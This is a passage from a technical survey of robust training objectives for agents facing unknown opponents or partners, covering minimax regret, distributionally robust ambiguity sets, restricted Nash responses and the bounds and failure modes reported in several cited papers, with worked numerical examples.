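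$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\beta}[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,o)] \;=\; \max_{\beta} \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\beta}[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,o)].$$

Villin and colleagues adapt a result about uncertain environments to prove that the payoff version of the game has a value, and they state that the regret version has one too. They assume finite sets of states and actions and a fixed number of steps. The expected payoff is then linear in the learner's mixing probabilities and in $\beta$, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The theorem also applies to regret, which is the expected best-response payoff minus the learner's expected payoff. The best-response term depends only on $\beta$ and is linear in it, so regret is also linear in both.

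For a fixed prior, the least possible expected regret on the right-hand side of the equation is the difference between the best expected payoff a player could get knowing its opponent's identity and the best it could get knowing only the prior. The minimax regret is therefore the most that knowing the opponent's identity could raise the player's expected payoff under any prior. In the two-type game, the worst prior puts 3/11 on type 1. A player who knows each opponent's type then wins all of its games against type 1 and 30% of the rest, or 49% in total, while a player who doesn't know wins 27%. The difference is the same 22 points.

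That prior is also the hardest mix of opponents for the maximin learner. It is no better as a training pool here, because every policy wins equally often against it. Solving the game requires a procedure that updates the prior and the policy together, such as gradient descent-ascent.

The linearity argument can fail when several copies of the learner play at once, which the setting of Villin and colleagues allows. Suppose three players each score 1 if they all choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. Two are copies of the learner, each choosing $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and the third always chooses $a$ or always chooses $b$. If the copies randomise independently, the expected payoff is $p^2$ or $(1-p)^2$, so the learner can guarantee only 1/4. If it knows the prior over the third player, it can score at least 1/2 on average by always choosing the likelier letter. The two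 sides of the equation therefore differ, and the game has no value unless the copies share a random draw. The problem doesn't arise when only one player is a copy of the learner.

Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond the training set, to partners who are close to the ones in it. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in each state and taking the largest total. If every partner that the learner may meet is within $\varepsilon$ of one in training, the worst-case regret of the minimax-regret policy rises by less than

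$$\varepsilon\, T^2\, \|\rho\|_\infty,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\|\rho\|_\infty$ the largest reward in a single step. The corresponding loss in worst-case payoff is half as large. The square appears because a slightly different action changes the reward now and can also lead to different states for the rest of the game.

This bound is weak, even for short games. When rewards can't be negative, regret never exceeds $T\|\rho\|_\infty$, so the bound adds information only if $\varepsilon T$ is below 1. In a game of 1,000 steps, the new partner's action probabilities would have to differ from a training partner's by less than 0.001 in total in every state. In Villin and colleagues' three-round Prisoner's Dilemma test, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a largest reward of 5, the bound allows regret to rise by 22.5, although no player can earn more than 15. The bound does show that regret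 doesn't jump as soon as a partner differs slightly from those in the training set, but good performance against noticeably different partners has to be shown by experiment.

### A lower bound for every mix of opponents

Aggarwal and How turn worst-case regret into a statement about payoff. In their main example, a Blue team must capture a flag hidden in one of several places, and a Red team knows the location, which is the hidden type $\theta$. Blue may have a prior belief about the location, but a deceptive Red team could make that belief wrong.

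Hold Red's policy fixed, and let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be Blue's expected payoff under type $\theta$. Write $V^*(\theta)$ for the most that Blue could get if it knew the type, and $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)$ for the difference. Aggarwal and How prove that for every distribution $\mu$ over types,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}[V(\pi;\theta)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}[V^*(\theta)] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta).$$

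The bound follows from the definition of regret. Under each type $\theta$, the payoff is $V^*(\theta)$ minus the regret, so the average payoff is the average of $V^*$ minus the average regret. The average regret can't exceed the largest regret, and replacing the average with the largest gives the bound. The two sides are equal if $\mu$ puts all its weight on the type with the highest regret.

Only the last term depends on Blue's policy. A minimax-regret policy minimizes that term, which raises the bound by the same amount for every $\mu$. The designer doesn't need to know $\mu$ or specify how far it may move.

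In the two-type game, if type 1 makes up a share $w$ of opponents, a player who knew each opponent's type would win $30 + 70w$ percent of games. The bound for the minimax-regret policy is about 22 points lower, at $8 + 70w$ percent. Here the policy's win rate equals the bound because its regret is the same against both types.

For the maximin policy, the bound is $70w - 43$ percent, which is negative when $w$ is below about 0.6, although the policy wins 27% whatever $w$ is. A higher bound therefore does not prove a higher payoff. Aggarwal and How similarly caution that, for a related bound of theirs, a method with a better certificate need not have a higher payoff under a given distribution, or a better worst case, than a method that optimises worst-case payoff directly.

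The bound also depends on how well any policy can do against the opponents, so it guarantees nothing against a population that nobody can beat. It holds only for a fixed Red policy. If Red changes its policy in response to Blue's, both $V^*$ and the regrets change, and the bound must be recomputed. Aggarwal and How therefore also define an equilibrium in which Red plays a best response to Blue under each type, but this equilibrium is much harder to compute. For a fixed Red policy in a finite game, Blue's problem is a linear program, which is a standard and easily solved kind of optimisation. When both policies vary, the regrets contain products of the two teams' probabilities, and Aggarwal and How use approximations.

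Because the rule uses no probabilities, it can also give a lot of weight to an unlikely type. In a small game that Aggarwal and How constructed, Blue chooses among five actions and expects three types with probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. In their minimax-regret solution, Blue has a 39% chance of playing an action suited only to the 5% type. Of the six methods they compared, this one had the lowest average payoff and the lowest worst-case payoff over all distributions in which that type stays below 15%. They address this by limiting the weight that rare types can receive.

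### The cost of the comparison

A designer can measure worst-case payoff by running the learner against each opponent, but measuring regret also requires a best response to each one. In a large game, this means a separate training run per opponent. Villin and colleagues call this the main drawback of the regret objective, and suggest approximating the best responses or using only a sample of the opponents.

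They also describe a condition under which worst-case payoff might work instead: for every opponent or group of partners in training, at least two policies must get different payoffs. This rules out type 3, against which every policy gets zero, but not a type that is nearly unbeatable. Suppose A wins 1% of games against type 3 and B wins none. The condition now holds, but the maximin learner plays A about 97% of the time to raise its worst case to just under 1%, and its win rate against type 2 falls to the same level. The minimax-regret learner still plays A with probability 8/11, because its regret against type 3 can't exceed one percentage point.

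Dennis and colleagues replace the unknown best response with a second agent that trains alongside the learner. They estimate regret as the second agent's payoff minus the learner's. This estimate is too low while the second agent is still learning. For example, a half-trained agent that plays A two-thirds of the time wins only 10% against type 2, where 30% is possible. If the learner minimises estimated regret using this 10% benchmark for type 2 and the correct benchmark for type 1, it plays A with probability 10/11 and wins less than 3% against type 2. The learner is least protected against opponents whose weaknesses nobody has found yet.

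The lower bound on payoff still holds when the best response is underestimated, because its proof works with any benchmark in place of $V^*$, as long as both terms use the same one. However, the policy that maximises the bound may then be the wrong one.

A more basic objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that the choice between two actions can depend on an unchosen third. If the designer of the two-type game must pick a single action, minimax regret favors A, whose largest regret is 30 points, over B, whose largest regret is 80. Adding an action C that wins 90% against type 2 and nothing against type 1 raises A's largest regret to 90 points. C's is 100 and B's is still 80, so the designer switches to B, even though A and B win as often against each type as before.

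One defence is that C is informative, because it shows that type 2 can be beaten and that losing to it is a bigger failure than it seemed. A learner that is allowed to mix policies would also use C rather than switch to B. But the effect makes training less stable, since the set of known policies keeps growing. Aggarwal and How note that each new policy can raise the best known payoff against some type, which increases every older policy's regret against that type.

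### Training that stalls

An adversary looks for high regret to find opponents the learner can learn from, but this fails if the learner can't tell them apart. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step example in which two agents each grab one of two objects and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Whatever the learner does, it has positive regret with at least one of them. Choosing at random limits its worst-case regret to 1/2, and more training can't reduce it further.

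Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain how such irreducible regret can stop learning. In their example, an adversary chooses mazes to maximize an agent's regret. Two of the mazes are T-shaped and look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 1 on each. The other mazes are ordinary ones that the agent could learn to solve. Their reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so regret on them cannot exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the two T-mazes, and the agent may never see an ordinary maze.

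The resulting policy is a minimax-regret policy, so the objective is at fault as well as the training. The same can happen with opponents. Suppose we add to the two-type game an opponent that reveals itself with an unusual opening move, and that one reply wins 20% of games against it while every other reply loses. A learner that never finds that reply has a regret of 20 points against this opponent. That is less than the 22 points it can't avoid in the original game, so it is no worse under the objective than a learner that plays the reply every time.

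Beukman and colleagues show the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. In some versions the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others it can't and the rewards are ten times larger. Random guessing in the hidden version gives a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret in the visible version is at most 2. A standard regret-based method therefore trained its agent almost entirely on hidden versions. The agent found the correct lever in those versions about 1 time in 64, which is the best possible, but it also failed when it could see the correct lever.

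Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve a sequence of games. After finding a minimax-regret policy, they fix its behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur in the mazes the adversary chose. They then look for a minimax-regret policy over the remaining mazes, keeping the fixed behaviour, and repeat. They prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and leaves regret unchanged on the earlier mazes. The largest regret on the remaining mazes can't rise, because keeping the old policy is always an option. In the lever game, the resulting agent was right every time it could see the answer and guessed when it couldn't.

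The method requires knowing whether a history could have come from an earlier case, which is easy with levers and harder with opponents. If the opponents already dealt with have some chance of playing every legal move, they could have produced any history, so the method has nothing left to refine. It works better against opponents with recognisable habits.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce stalling, and they say that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Sometimes one policy can do well everywhere, so no regret is irreducible. The crudeness of current regret estimates also makes the problem milder, so better estimates could make it worse.

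### Teammates that sabotage the game

So far the opponents have come from a given set. When a designer instead trains new ones to maximise the learner's regret, their incentives matter too. This causes the most trouble in cooperative games, where the learner will be tested with teammates who share its reward and want to succeed.

Regret removes the incentive to be completely useless, since a teammate with whom nobody can score produces no regret. It doesn't remove the incentive to be bad. Wang and colleagues give this example of the team's reward:

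| Learner's action | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate plays X, the learner's choice makes no difference, so its regret is zero. If the teammate plays Y, the learner has some regret unless it always plays A. A teammate trained to maximise regret therefore plays Y, and the team's reward falls from 5 to 1 or less.

Wang and colleagues respond by restricting the opponent set to competent teammates, those whose team earns at least $K$ when they play with their best response. To train one, they reward it for the learner's regret plus $\lambda$ times the return $V^*$ that it earns with its best response, both measured from the start of the game:

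$$\max_{o}\ \ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, o) + \lambda\, V^*(o).$$

This is the per-trajectory version. Their first theorem bounds how incompetent a teammate that maximises this sum can be:

$$V^*(o) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\, R^{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\, R^{\min}.$$

Here $R^{\max}$ is the highest return any team can reach, and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest return the current learner can get with any teammate. Regret is never negative, so the most competent teammate available scores at least $\lambda R^{\max}$, and the teammate that maximises the score must score at least as much. The maximising teammate's regret is at most $V^*(o) - R^{\min}$, and combining these two facts gives the bound. If returns run from 0 to 100, $\lambda = 1$ guarantees a competence of at least 50, and $\lambda = 4$ guarantees at least 80.

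In the table above, a much smaller weight is enough. If the learner plays A half the time, any $\lambda$ above 1/8 makes the teammate prefer X. The learner then has no regret left to reduce, and it never learns that A is the better action with a partner who plays Y. This is a problem only if the learner will have to work with such unskilled partners.

This constraint applies only at the start of the game, so a teammate still counts as competent if it cooperates perfectly in every situation that arises with its best response but sabotages the game everywhere else. Such a teammate causes high regret in any learner that leaves those situations.

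Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot chef in a kitchen that is one narrow corridor. The robot cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it shuts down for safety for the rest of the episode. A best-response partner keeps its distance and never triggers the shutdown, so the robot counts as competent when measured from the start of the episode. Once the robot has shut down, it blocks the corridor and no partner can finish a dish.

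The robot might behave this way because its designers put safety first, or because its training rewarded it for the learner's regret. Since the behaviour is the same either way, Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can raise its score by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the learner, meaning that even the best partner would do badly with it from there on. Lowering the learner's return isn't enough. If another partner could have done well with the teammate from the same position, the learner has met an unfamiliar convention, as the training intends.

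Their per-state version applies both parts of the objective throughout the game:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_L}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(s) + \lambda_1 V^*(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_B}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(s) + \lambda_2 V^*(s)\big].$$

Here $d_L$ is the distribution of states that the teammate visits with the learner, and $d_B$ is the distribution it visits with its best response. $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best partner could still obtain from state $s$, and $\mathrm{Reg}(s)$ is how far the learner's return falls short of $V^*(s)$. The objective now penalizes a safety stop, because the stop lowers $V^*$ in every blocked state that the robot reaches with the learner.

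The second theorem bounds competence over these states. When both weights equal $\lambda$, it has the same form as the first, except that $V^*$ is averaged over states drawn half from $d_L$ and half from $d_B$, and $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ are redefined to match. In a small repeated game with an explicit sabotage action, Wang and colleagues found that teammates trained on plain per-trajectory regret were almost certain to take that action in more than a third of states, while ROTATE's teammates almost never took it.

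The theorem is about an average, so a teammate can still perform very badly in states that it seldom visits. It also assumes a teammate that maximises the objective exactly, but a trained network only does so approximately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain why competence in these states should make the learner better. The objective also penalises safety stops whatever their purpose, so a learner trained this way is less likely to practise with a robot that halts when crowded, even if it will later share a kitchen with one.

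## Protection against a limited set of opponent distributions

A designer often knows roughly which opponents are common but not their exact frequencies. Neither the maximin objective nor minimax regret uses this knowledge. A distributionally robust objective starts from the designer's best guess at the opponent distribution, called the nominal distribution, and protects the learner against distributions that differ from it by a limited amount.

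### The objective

Let $D$ be the nominal distribution. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}_r(D)$ contains every distribution over opponents that lies within a radius $r$ of $D$, by some measure of distance. The learner looks for a policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_r(D)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\,[\,u(\pi, o)\,].$$

A radius of zero gives the ordinary objective $J_D$, and a radius large enough to include every distribution gives the maximin objective. For simplicity, Villin and colleagues optimise against all possible priors, but they note that a designer who has a prior could search only a small ball around it.

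In the two-type game, suppose the designer expects equal numbers of each type, but the share $w$ of type 1 may differ from 1/2 by up to $r$. A wins more games than B when $w$ is above 3/11, so the learner always plays A if every share in this range is above 3/11. Once the lowest share falls below 3/11, the solution jumps to the maximin mix.

| Radius | Share of type 1 | Best policy | Guaranteed win rate | Win rate at 50/50 |
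|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | Always A | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 40–60% | Always A | 40% | 50% |
| 20 points | 30–70% | Always A | 30% | 50% |
| 25 points | 25–75% | A with probability 1/11 | 27% | 27% |
| 50 points | 0–100% | A with probability 1/11 | 27% | 27% |

The jump comes at a radius of 5/22, or about 23 points. Just beyond it, the robust policy gives up too much for the extra protection. At a radius of 25 points, always playing A would guarantee 25%. The robust policy gains 2 points over that in the worst case but loses 23 if the designer's guess was right. Like the maximin objective, this objective doesn't account for that loss.

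### A model that may be wrong

Johanson and colleagues build their set around a model of one opponent. They imagine a new version of a poker program whose old version the designer has already studied. The designer might expect the new program to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. If $\hat{o}$ is the model and $p$ the probability that the opponent follows it, a restricted Nash response attains

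$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[\,p\,u(\pi, \hat{o}) + (1-p)\,\min_{o}\,u(\pi, o)\Big].$$

The ambiguity set contains every mixture that puts at least $p$ of its weight on the model. Statisticians call this a contamination set. Setting $p = 1$ gives a best response to the model, and $p = 0$ gives a maximin policy.

Suppose the model in the two-type game is an opponent who is type 1 half the time, and a free opponent must also be one of the two types. The free opponent does the most harm to A by always being type 2, which lowers the overall share of type 1 to $p/2$. That share reaches 3/11 at $p = 6/11$. So if the designer's trust in the model, $p$, is above about 55%, the learner always plays A and never beats type 2.

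To compute a restricted response, Johanson and colleagues add a chance move at the start of the game that determines whether the opponent must follow the model for that hand. The learner doesn't see the outcome. The learner's equilibrium policy in this modified game is a restricted response in the original, so existing equilibrium solvers can find it. For a simplified version of limit hold'em with 6.45 billion states, the computation took less than a day.

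Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that the free opponent knows the learner is preparing for the model, so it generally plays differently from an equilibrium opponent in the original game. A learner that computes a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium opponent would solve an easier problem and fail to account for this difference.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the lowest payoff is the value of the game $v$ minus the policy's exploitability $\varepsilon(\pi)$, so the objective becomes

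$$p\,u(\pi, \hat{o}) + (1-p)\,\big(v - \varepsilon(\pi)\big).$$

A restricted response wins at least as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable, since otherwise that policy would score higher for any $p$ above zero. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling had proposed searching for such policies directly, but their method was practical only for games as small as rock-paper-scissors.

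The formula also limits the damage if the model is wrong. An equilibrium policy has no exploitability, and the restricted response must score at least as high, so

$$\varepsilon(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[u(\pi,\hat{o}) - u(\pi^*,\hat{o})\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium policy. For always playing A at $p = 6/11$, the extra winnings against the model are 5/22 and the multiplier is 6/5. The bound is then 3/11, which is exactly A's exploitability. The multiplier is 3 at $p = 0.75$ and 19 at $p = 0.95$, so the protection weakens quickly as trust in the model approaches certainty.

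Since the free opponent may use any legal policy, the set includes behaviour that nobody has seen. It still excludes opponents who often take actions that the model never takes. If the model always calls at its first decision and $p$ is 75%, every opponent in the set calls there at least 75% of the time, so an opponent that folds there half the time is outside the set.

Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that restricted responses overfit opponent models built from few observations. These models assume that the opponent calls in any situation where its play has not been observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$, the level of trust in the model, made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Johanson and Bowling therefore set the level of trust separately for each situation, according to how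 much data they have about the opponent's play there.

### A ball around a changing belief

A learner can also revise the nominal distribution during play. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) does this with one-tenth-scale self-driving race cars. It first uses self-play to produce a varied library of prototype opponents. During a race, the car keeps a belief $w$, which gives each prototype $i$ a probability $w_i$, and updates it based on how its rival drives.

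For each manoeuvre it considers, the car estimates an expected cost $c_i$ against each prototype. It then computes a robust cost,

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i c_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \frac{(q_i - w_i)^2}{w_i} \le \rho,$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution over the prototypes, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest robust cost. The sum in the constraint is the chi-squared divergence between $q$ and $w$. Dividing by $w_i$ makes it expensive to raise the share of a rare prototype. With the other prototypes shrinking in proportion, a rise from 1% to 11% uses about 25 times as much of the allowance $\rho$ as a rise from 50% to 60%. A prototype with no weight in the belief must stay at zero.

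If no share in the worst distribution has fallen to zero, the robust cost equals the average cost plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the costs under $w$. The added term penalises manoeuvres whose result depends heavily on who the rival is. This penalty shrinks as the belief settles on one prototype, because the standard deviation falls while $\rho$ stays the same. In the two-type game with equal shares, A's win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so always playing A guarantees a win rate of $0.5 - 0.5\sqrt{\rho}$. The switch to the maximin mix happens at a $\rho$ of about 0.21.

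The car has about a tenth of a second to choose, so it samples eight prototypes from its belief instead of checking them all. Sinha and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.008 to 8. For eight equally weighted samples, a ball of radius 7 contains every distribution over them, so $\rho = 8$ amounts to a worst case over the sampled prototypes. The table gives win rates in simulated races against ten prototypes and two cars that people designed separately.

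| Opponents | Belief updated during the race | $\rho = 0.008$ | $\rho = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prototypes | No | 59% | 50% |
| Ten prototypes | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| Separate car 1 | No | 63% | 48% |
| Separate car 1 | Yes | 68% | 72% |
| Separate car 2 | No | 49% | 57% |
| Separate car 2 | Yes | 59% | 74% |

Without updating, using the largest ball lowered performance against the prototypes by 9 points, and updating eliminated that loss. The largest ball also made driving safer, reducing the share of time the cars were within half a second of colliding from 7.9% to 5.8%, though Sinha and colleagues measured this only in races without updating.

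Against the two separate cars, the cautious car that updated its belief had the highest win rate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar driver matches none of the prototypes, so the belief stays spread out and the car remains careful. This is a hypothesis, and two opponents are too few to establish it. The work is an early demonstration, and it used the physical cars only to check that the opponent modelling carried over from simulation. Identifying the rival took about 15 seconds in simulation and required roughly four times as many observations on the real track.

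### Balls around equilibrium play

The nominal distribution can come from the equilibrium itself instead of from data. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) centre each player's ambiguity set on the other players' equilibrium policies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's policy maximises that player's lowest expected payoff over a ball around the others' policies. A radius of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a very large one gives every player a maximin policy.

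The measure of distance matters because players in equilibrium often have actions they never use. Suppose a family always waits at the kerb in equilibrium. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite between never crossing and crossing 1% of the time. A KL ball of any finite radius around the family's equilibrium strategy therefore contains only that strategy, and the same is true of a chi-squared ball.

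*Distributionally Robust Games* (Bauso, Gao and Tembine, 2018) uses a general family of such divergences and requires that a shifted distribution assign zero probability to anything the nominal one rules out. This restriction is less of a problem in that setting, where the uncertainty is about the state of nature. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) also considers uncertain payoffs rather than uncertain opponents.

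Lanzetti and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The designer sets the distance between each pair of actions and can place similar actions closer together. If every pair is one unit apart, a ball of radius 0.03 contains every opponent that shifts up to 3% of its probability to other actions, including ones it never used in equilibrium.

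In their main example, a self-driving car approaches a family at the roadside. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The car does best if it keeps its speed and the family waits, but in a collision at full speed the car loses 50 and the family loses 100.

| Radius | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; one mixed equilibrium |
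| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; one mixed equilibrium |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

At a radius of zero, the car may speed past, assuming nobody will step out. With maximin policies, the car stops and the family still waits. The outcome where the car slows down and the family waits appears only at intermediate radii. Slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining speed even if only 3% of families cross. The thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for the example. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too, but they didn't test any drivers.

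They prove that a strategically robust equilibrium exists under the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, such as finitely many actions. A player's worst-case payoff is concave in its own policy, and the ball changes continuously as its centre moves, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies.

The second result concerns computation. Each ball contains infinitely many distributions, and even measuring the distance between two of them means solving an optimisation problem. To avoid searching the ball directly, Lanzetti and colleagues imagine an adversary that can replace the opponent's action but incurs a penalty per unit of distance, and they search for the right penalty. They show that computing an approximate robust equilibrium in a finite game belongs to PPAD, the complexity class whose hardest problems include approximating a Nash equilibrium. In this sense the robust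 version is no harder than the ordinary one, which is already hard with two players.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, protecting against a ball of opponents centred on equilibrium play does not change the solution. An equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game against every opponent, and no policy can get more than that value against the opponent at the centre of the ball. Restricted responses do change the solution because the opponent model at the centre of their set makes mistakes that the learner can exploit.

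With three or more players, the ball also contains distributions in which the other players change their behaviour together. In the Offense-Defense game, for example, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Any positive radius makes player 0 defend, because the ball then contains distributions in which the other two both attack it with small probability.

Caution can even raise every player's payoff. Suppose two players each decide whether to pay 0.4 for a shared good that is worth 1 to each of them and needs only one contributor. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes 60% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.6. If each guards against a 20-percentage-point fall in the other's contribution rate, both contribute 80% of the time and expect 0.64. Lanzetti and colleagues found similar gains in an inspection game and a traffic-routing game. In the shared-good example,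 the gain depends on both players being cautious, since a player who trusted the other to contribute 80% of the time would do better by never contributing.

### Keeping rare opponents rare

A ball limits how far the whole distribution can move. Aggarwal and How argue that this is the wrong limit when an opponent is deceptive and may change its behaviour completely. Suppose the Blue team expects the flag to be in one of three places, with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, but the Red team actually uses 0%, 5% and 95%. A chi-squared ball needs a radius of about 2.03 to contain this shift. A ball of that size would also allow the second location to rise from 10% to 53%, even if the terrain made it a difficult place to hide a flag.

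Aggarwal and How instead define a set that keeps rare types rare and puts no other limit on the opponent's distribution. The designer chooses a threshold $\delta$. A distribution belongs to the set if every group of types whose total nominal probability is at most $\delta$ still has a total of at most $\delta$. In the flag example with $\delta = 0.1$, the second location's probability can't exceed 10%, but the other two locations can split the rest in any way, so the set contains the Red team's shift.

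Their numerical example has five types with nominal probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%. The table shows how the threshold affects the third and fourth types.

| $\delta$ | Groups limited to $\delta$ | Most the 15% type can reach | Most the 3% type can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | The 3% type; the 12% type | 100% | 12% |
| 0.20 | The 15% and 3% types together; the 3% and 12% types together | 20% | 20% |
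| 0.30 | The 15%, 3% and 12% types together | 30% | 30% |

With $\delta = 0.12$, every opponent could be of the type that the designer expected 15% of the time. Few balls around the nominal distribution would contain such an extreme shift while keeping the probability of the 12% type at 12%.

Unlike increasing a radius, raising the threshold doesn't always give more protection. Raising it from 0.12 to 0.20 lets the 3% type become more common but cuts the limit on the 15% type from 100% to 20%. In the two-type game with equal shares, any $\delta$ below 0.5 allows every mix, since neither type counts as rare. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ allows only the nominal mix, and raising it further makes the set larger again. A designer therefore has to check which distributions a given threshold allows.

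Aggarwal and How minimise the largest expected regret over the distributions in the set. Suppose a policy has regrets of 10, 20, 5, 60 and 0 points against the five types. Plain minimax regret scores the policy by its largest regret, which is 60. With $\delta = 0.12$, the worst allowed distribution puts 12% of its weight on the 60-point type and 88% on the 20-point type, for an expected regret of 24.8. The regret certificate then holds for every distribution in the set, with a bound of 24.8 instead of 60.

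The choice between payoff and regret still matters with a limited set. Suppose the share of type 1 in the two-type game may vary by $r$ around 50%. A learner that minimises worst-case expected regret, like one that maximises worst-case payoff, always plays A unless the lowest possible share is below 3/11. Below that threshold, the regret learner plays A with probability 8/11, the minimax-regret mix, while the payoff learner plays it with probability 1/11. At a radius of 25 points, the regret learner wins 43% of games at the nominal shares and at least 26% at any shares in the set. The payoff learner wins 27% in both cases. Minimising regret therefore lowers the guaranteed win rate by about 2 points but raises the expected win rate at the nominal shares by 16 points.

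### Choosing the size of the set

The designer chooses the radius, and its value means little without the set it describes. The two-type learner switches away from always playing A at a radius of 0.23 if the limit is on type 1's share, at 0.21 for a chi-squared ball, and at $p = 0.55$ for a restricted response. All three numbers correspond to the same fall in type 1's share of the opponents, from 50% to 27%.

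One way to choose $p$ is to decide how much exploitability to accept. In their poker tournament, Johanson and colleagues picked $p$ separately for each modelled program so that the response's exploitability was close to 0.1 small bets per hand. With this method, the designer doesn't need to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. Milec and colleagues interpret $1-p$ as the probability of meeting a worst-case opponent, which is easy to understand but hard to estimate from past games.

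If the nominal distribution comes from a sample of opponents, the amount of data can guide how large the set should be. Bauso and colleagues analyse balls whose radius shrinks at least in proportion to the number of observations. Johanson and Bowling apply a similar idea to each decision in poker. More data justifies a smaller set only if future opponents come from the same population, not if the population changes later or an opponent deliberately differs from those in the sample.

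When an opponent might deliberately change its strategy, evidence of what it can do is more useful than evidence of what it has done. Aggarwal and How say that their set suits cases where terrain or other physical constraints limit how often a flag can be in a given place. If a location has been rare only because the Red team preferred others, the team could start using it more often.

Designers can also try several radii and keep the one that performs best, but tests against the library alone may not show which radius works best against other opponents. When the *FormulaZero* car updated its belief, its win rate against the library's ten prototypes stayed between 57% and 60% at all six radii. Against the second separate car, it won 59% of races with the smallest radius and 74% with the largest.

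### Partners outside the training set

Distributions over a fixed list of opponents differ only in how often each opponent appears, so none of them covers an opponent outside the list. To draw any conclusion about an unlisted opponent, the designer has to relate its behaviour to that of an opponent used in training. The closeness bound of Villin and colleagues does this for partners in cooperative games.

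If a new partner is within $\varepsilon$ of a training partner in every state, any policy's payoffs with the two partners differ by less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2\|\rho\|_\infty$. Doubling the game length $T$ therefore quadruples the bound.

This growth is realistic if a single mistake ruins the rest of the game. Suppose a partner has a 0.1% chance at each step of shutting down permanently, while its neighbour in training never does. Their action probabilities differ by a total of 0.002. In a game of 100 steps worth 1 point each, the team loses about 5 points on average, compared with a bound of 10.

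In other games the bound is far too pessimistic. If each step is a fresh round and neither player remembers earlier ones, an odd action affects only the current round, so the total loss is at most $\varepsilon T \|\rho\|_\infty$. With 1,000 rounds worth 1 point each and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 1 point, compared with 500 under the general bound. The distance also depends on the state where the two partners differ most, even if the game never reaches it, so two partners can be at the maximum distance and still give the learner identical results.

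Villin and colleagues tested their minimax-regret policy in the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with 512 new partners, sampled from policies within 0.5 of the training partners. The policy's largest regret rose by 0.56, from 3.79 in training to 4.35 with the new partners, while the bound allowed an increase of 22.5. Random sampling is unlikely to find the most harmful partner within that distance, so the true worst case may be higher.

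The bound limits the worst case but gives no stronger guarantee for the average because, as Villin and colleagues point out, every new partner might resemble the training partner with whom the learner does worst. An ambiguity set can improve the guarantee for the average. If we match each new partner to its neighbour in training, and the resulting shares of training partners form a distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_r(D)$, then the learner's average payoff is at least the amount guaranteed over that set, minus $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2\|\rho\|_\infty$. The designer must then justify both $r$ and $\varepsilon$. For human partners, $\varepsilon$ is harder to justify because nobody can measure their action probabilities in every state.

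## Opponents that react to the learner

The objectives so far assume that opponents keep the same policy from one game to the next. In repeated play, both the opponent and the learner may adapt. This makes it harder to say how well the learner could have done, because the opponent would have reacted differently if the learner had played differently.

### External regret and policy regret

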